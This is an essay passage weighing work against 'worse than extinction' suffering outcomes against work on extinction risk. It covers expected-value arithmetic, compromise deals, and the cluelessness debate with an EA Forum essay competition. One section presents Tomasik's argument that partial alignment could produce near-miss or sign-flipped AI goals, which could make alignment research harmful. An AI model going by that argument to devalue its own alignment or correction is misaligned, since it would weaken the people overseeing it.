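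In one online discussion, a participant guessed that the worst outcomes are about 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the available measures against them are perhaps 10 times less effective than those against extinction. On those figures, the worst outcomes would have to be 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on them to do as much good. If only people alive today count and lasting torment is ten times as bad as death, this work does 1% as much good as work on extinction, though it could still be well worth its cost.

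Counting future victims isn't enough to get from 10 to 1,000, because extinction also prevents vast numbers of happy lives, and someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally has to count those too. Supporters usually have to give suffering much more weight than happiness, or hold that creating happy people has no value and then count astronomical numbers of victims. One suffering-focused writer estimates that preventing suffering clearly comes first in practice only on views where extreme suffering matters roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as the best happiness. Participants in Caviola's experiments gave misery only somewhat more weight than happiness.

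A higher probability would also strengthen the case for putting these measures first. If the worst outcomes were as likely as extinction, as Sotala and Gloor claim s-risks are, the factor of 100 would disappear. Measures a tenth as effective against an outcome 10 times as bad would then do as much good as work on extinction. But Sotala and Gloor's claim covers futures that are good overall and futures whose victims don't exist yet, so supporters can't simply combine that probability with a figure for torment among people alive today.

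Averages can also make the worst outcomes look too important. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that torment is a million times as bad as extinction and a 50% chance that the two are equally bad. If they use extinction as the unit, torment is on average about 500,000 times as bad. But if they use torment as the unit, extinction is either a millionth as bad or equally bad, which averages to about half as bad. Torment now seems only twice as bad as extinction, although the person's beliefs haven't changed. A supporter who quotes the first average should explain why they chose that unit.

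The popularity of a cause does not show how high a priority it should be, either. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift in longtermists' focus in recent years from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Its author thinks the shift may have sociological causes and is unsure how much to infer from it.

### Each side spends a little

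People who disagree about priorities can still make a deal. In one described in the same discussion, everyone spends some time thinking about s-risks and takes the easiest steps against them. In return, people who put suffering first do fewer things that might make the destruction of the world more likely. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, says the two camps have argued over the value of reducing extinction risk alone, but both want the long-term future to go better if civilisation survives.

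The deal may require little of people who care most about extinction. Suppose they have $100 million, and their last million would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. If the same money would lower the risk of an outcome worse than extinction by 1 in 500,000, they should move it even without a deal. If it would lower that risk by only 1 in 10 million, moving it is a concession unless they think the outcome is far worse than extinction. In return, they get cooperation. The participant who proposed the deal also hoped it would give suffering-focused people less reason to spend their time promoting their values, because he thought such promotion would be bad for people who give happiness more weight.

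Suffering-focused people may give up more by their own standards. Some of them expect a civilisation that spreads through space to increase total suffering, yet under the deal they would not work against its survival. However, nearly all ordinary moral views already forbid trying to cause everyone's death, and suffering-focused writers also advise against increasing the risk of extinction or sabotaging other people's work. In practice, suffering-focused people mostly give up the chance to argue for other priorities.

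Gloor gives an example of how such a deal might work inside an AI. An AI built to create happy minds might cause suffering as a by-product. If it also took account of people who want to prevent suffering, it might avoid most of that suffering while creating, say, no more than 15% fewer happy minds. The figure is only illustrative, and in an enormous future a 15% reduction would be a large loss to anyone who values those minds.

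The deal is also unenforceable, because neither camp can make promises for all its members. It justifies only the cheapest steps, and someone who accepts a small budget as a compromise hasn't agreed that s-risks should come first.

### When preventing torment makes extinction more likely

Suppose a company can make a change to an AI's design that lowers the chance of a worst outcome by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. Removing the AI's detailed knowledge of human values might do this, if it made torment less likely after a failure but also made the AI slightly worse at protecting people. Both shifts in probability are 1 in 1,000. Even a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million would count them both, so it can't settle whether the company should make the change.

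The company is exchanging a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst outcome for an equal chance of extinction, so the chance that neither happens stays the same. Anyone who goes by expected value and thinks the worst outcome is worse than extinction should favour the exchange, even if they give suffering no special priority.

The choice is harder if the risk of extinction rises by more. Let a good future be worth G, extinction 0 and the worst outcome −B. If the design lowers the chance of the worst outcome by a and raises the chance of extinction by b, the expected value changes by

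a × (G + B) − b × G.

The largest acceptable b is therefore a × (1 + B/G). The table gives this limit for several views, where a is 0.1 percentage points.

| View | Equal exchange | Largest acceptable rise in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count, and torment is ten times as bad as death for them | Accept | 1 point |
| Only people alive now count, and the victims would all be future digital minds | Reject | None |
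| Happiness and suffering count equally, and the worst future is as bad as a good one is good | Accept | 0.2 points |
| Happiness and suffering count equally, and the "worst outcome" is a future where 99% are happy and 1% equally miserable | Reject | 0.002 points |
| The worst future is 100 times as bad as a good one is good | Accept | 10.1 points |
| Creating happy people has no value, and 10²⁵ future beings would suffer | Accept | No limit |

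The fourth row is the most likely to cause confusion. Such a future can meet the definition of an s-risk, but a classical utilitarian would much prefer it to extinction. The company therefore has to say which outcome it means before asking anyone to accept a higher risk of extinction.

People who limit how good or bad an outcome can be will probably get an answer near the third row, if the two limits are about equally far from extinction. People who give priority to the worst off will accept a somewhat larger rise. People who rely on duties not to harm may reject both designs, because each imposes a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it. They would probably want the company to delay the system.

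In the last row, maximising expected value would mean choosing near-certain extinction over a 0.1-point chance of the worst outcome. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to add a limit, such as a duty not to kill, or reject one of the premises that lead to it.

### Near misses and alignment work

In his work on near misses, Tomasik explains how a conflict like this could arise from ordinary safety research. An AI that maximises paperclips has no goal that concerns people. As developers bring an AI's goals closer to human values, the AI becomes more likely to care about minds in a slightly mistaken way.

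He gives an everyday example, from the 2016 US presidential election, of a reply that was dangerous because it was almost correct. A member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff wrote that a fraudulent email to the campaign chairman was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". The right word would have protected the account, and gibberish would probably have done no harm.

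The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, zero if someone succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. More alignment research could therefore raise or lower this risk, depending on how far the field has already come.

The usual reply is that alignment reduces the risk of both extinction and extreme suffering. An uncontrolled AI would have no reason to avoid creating workers or simulations that suffer, whereas an AI that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to prevent it. Some invented numbers show when this reply works. Suppose research lowers the chance of an uncontrolled AI that kills everyone from 10% to 5%, but one of the five points saved becomes a near miss. If 1 in 1,000 uncontrolled AIs and 1 in 100 near misses lead to the worst outcome, the chance of that outcome changes by

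0.01 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The research has made the worst outcome slightly more likely, but it has lowered the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points, which is 1,000 times as large as the increase in the risk of the worst outcome. By the earlier formula, a person should oppose the research only if the worst outcome is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good. If fewer than 1 in 200 near misses lead to the worst outcome, the research lowers both risks.

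Tomasik also describes a more extreme calculation. If the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and a sign flip would produce the maximum, then a chance of a sign flip above one in a million could make it harmful to give an AI any concern for suffering. He calls the calculation simplistic and has no firm view on its conclusion. It also depends on giving a tiny probability its full weight and putting no limit on how much the harm counts, so someone who rejects those premises can't use it against alignment research.

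Even so, alignment might not always help with both risks. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with today's values could make our moral mistakes permanent. An AI that faithfully followed people who ignore animals or digital minds might protect every living person and still cause enormous suffering.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by choosing which alignment problems to solve first, as Gloor recommends. A system that lets people correct it gives them more time to notice a near miss and also helps prevent extinction. Prioritizing in this way seems better than doing less alignment research.

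### Not knowing whether a measure helps

A case for these measures that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities of enormous harm still faces a serious objection. We may have no idea whether a measure makes the world better overall, even if it clearly does what its designers intended.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) presents the argument in three steps. The argument is about impartial altruism, which counts everything that happens to anyone, however far away.

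1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too vague, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is that vague, because there are many possible consequences we haven't thought of and others we can describe only roughly.

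He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other. But people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the total consequences.

DiGiovanni thinks a single probability is often arbitrary, so we should use an imprecise probability, a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in the details. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that these ranges are usually too wide for us to compare strategies.

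Suppose reasonable estimates of a safeguard's effect on some overall measure of value range from −3 to +5, and doing nothing has an effect of 0. Under a strict rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it does better on every reasonable estimate, so neither option is better here. They aren't equally good either. If they were, improving the safeguard by one point would make it better than doing nothing, but its range would then be −2 to +6, which still includes estimates below 0.

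DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the overall direction of the unforeseen effects gives us no reason to think they cancel out exactly. Discovering a new effect should also change what we expect of those still unknown. For example, research on near misses gave people who already favoured alignment work a new reason to worry about that work.

Another common reply is that our judgements only have to be slightly better than chance. We make many ordinary decisions this way, without being able to foresee everything. DiGiovanni answers that ordinary judgements deserve trust when we understand how an action works and have a record of success in similar cases. We have neither that understanding nor such a record for an action's effects across the whole future.

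The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies in August 2026. It attracted 76 essays, and DiGiovanni was one of the three judges (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, argues that the strict rule still lets us exclude some actions. For instance, suppose action A is worth 10 on one reasonable estimate and 0 on another, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and C is worth 4 on both. C is never the best choice, and tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 on either estimate, so we have a reason to prefer the coin toss to C.

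Jesse Clifton, another judge, admired this argument but doubted it should carry much weight in practice. An action can be best on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding shared second place for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. He objects that a tiny change in one estimate can reverse the strict rule's verdict. If a safeguard's effect ranges from +0.1 to +8, the rule favours it, but a single new estimate of −0.1 is enough to make it incomparable with doing nothing. He would allow one action to be better justified than another to some degree. One formula he offers as an example divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of half their widths. For the range from −3 to +5, compared with exactly 0, this gives

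1 / 4 = 0.25,

which is weak support for the safeguard. Clifton replied that the ends of the ranges are themselves so unclear that we may not be able to calculate even a degree of support.

The other second-place essay proposes that we judge an action by which individual people it seems to help or harm, and set aside anyone for whom we have no idea. This would keep some of the vaguest effects out of our decisions. But DiGiovanni doubts that it would guide action in practice, because even a donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

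According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges saw some promise in the winning essays, but "their minds have not been significantly changed". This verdict carries limited weight because one of the judges wrote the argument under attack. Many people will also find the argument's consequences hard to accept. For example, we might not even be able to say, on impartial grounds, that preventing malaria does more good than granting wishes to sick children.

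The objection weakens claims about priority the most. Ranking s-risk work above extinction work on cosmic grounds requires comparing their total consequences, and people dispute whether either total is good or bad. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that even preventing extinction could do more harm than good, partly because its value depends on how the extinction would have happened.

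A cheap check is much easier to defend, because a company can justify it without claiming to know its effect on the whole future. The company can measure how many reversed reward models the test catches, and engineers have long experience with similar checks. It still has to decide that it may ignore distant, unforeseeable effects. DiGiovanni says that people who do this should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. A supporter who ignores distant effects when defending a check can't then use them to argue that the check should come first.

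### When a modest case relies on extreme premises

The capped test can reveal when the case for a measure relies on astronomical stakes. For example, the capped benefit of the backup goal discussed earlier falls from $40 billion to zero if all the victims are future digital minds.

Another warning sign is a recommendation that doesn't state the measure's downsides. Someone who recommends a measure regardless of its downsides is assuming either that the stakes have no limit or that preventing suffering takes priority over everything else. The stated downsides should include any added risk of extinction, even if only as a range.

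Supporters may also justify a measure by its ordinary benefits but rank it by an extreme outcome. Suppose a $10 million programme to test military AI has a capped benefit of $50 million, while a $100 million pandemic programme has a capped benefit of $2 billion. Both are worth funding, but the pandemic programme returns $20 per dollar and the AI programme returns $5. A supporter might defend the AI programme by its ordinary military benefits, then put it first because a war between AIs could create 10²⁵ suffering minds. The ordinary benefits justify the $10 million, but only the possibility of those minds puts the AI programme first.
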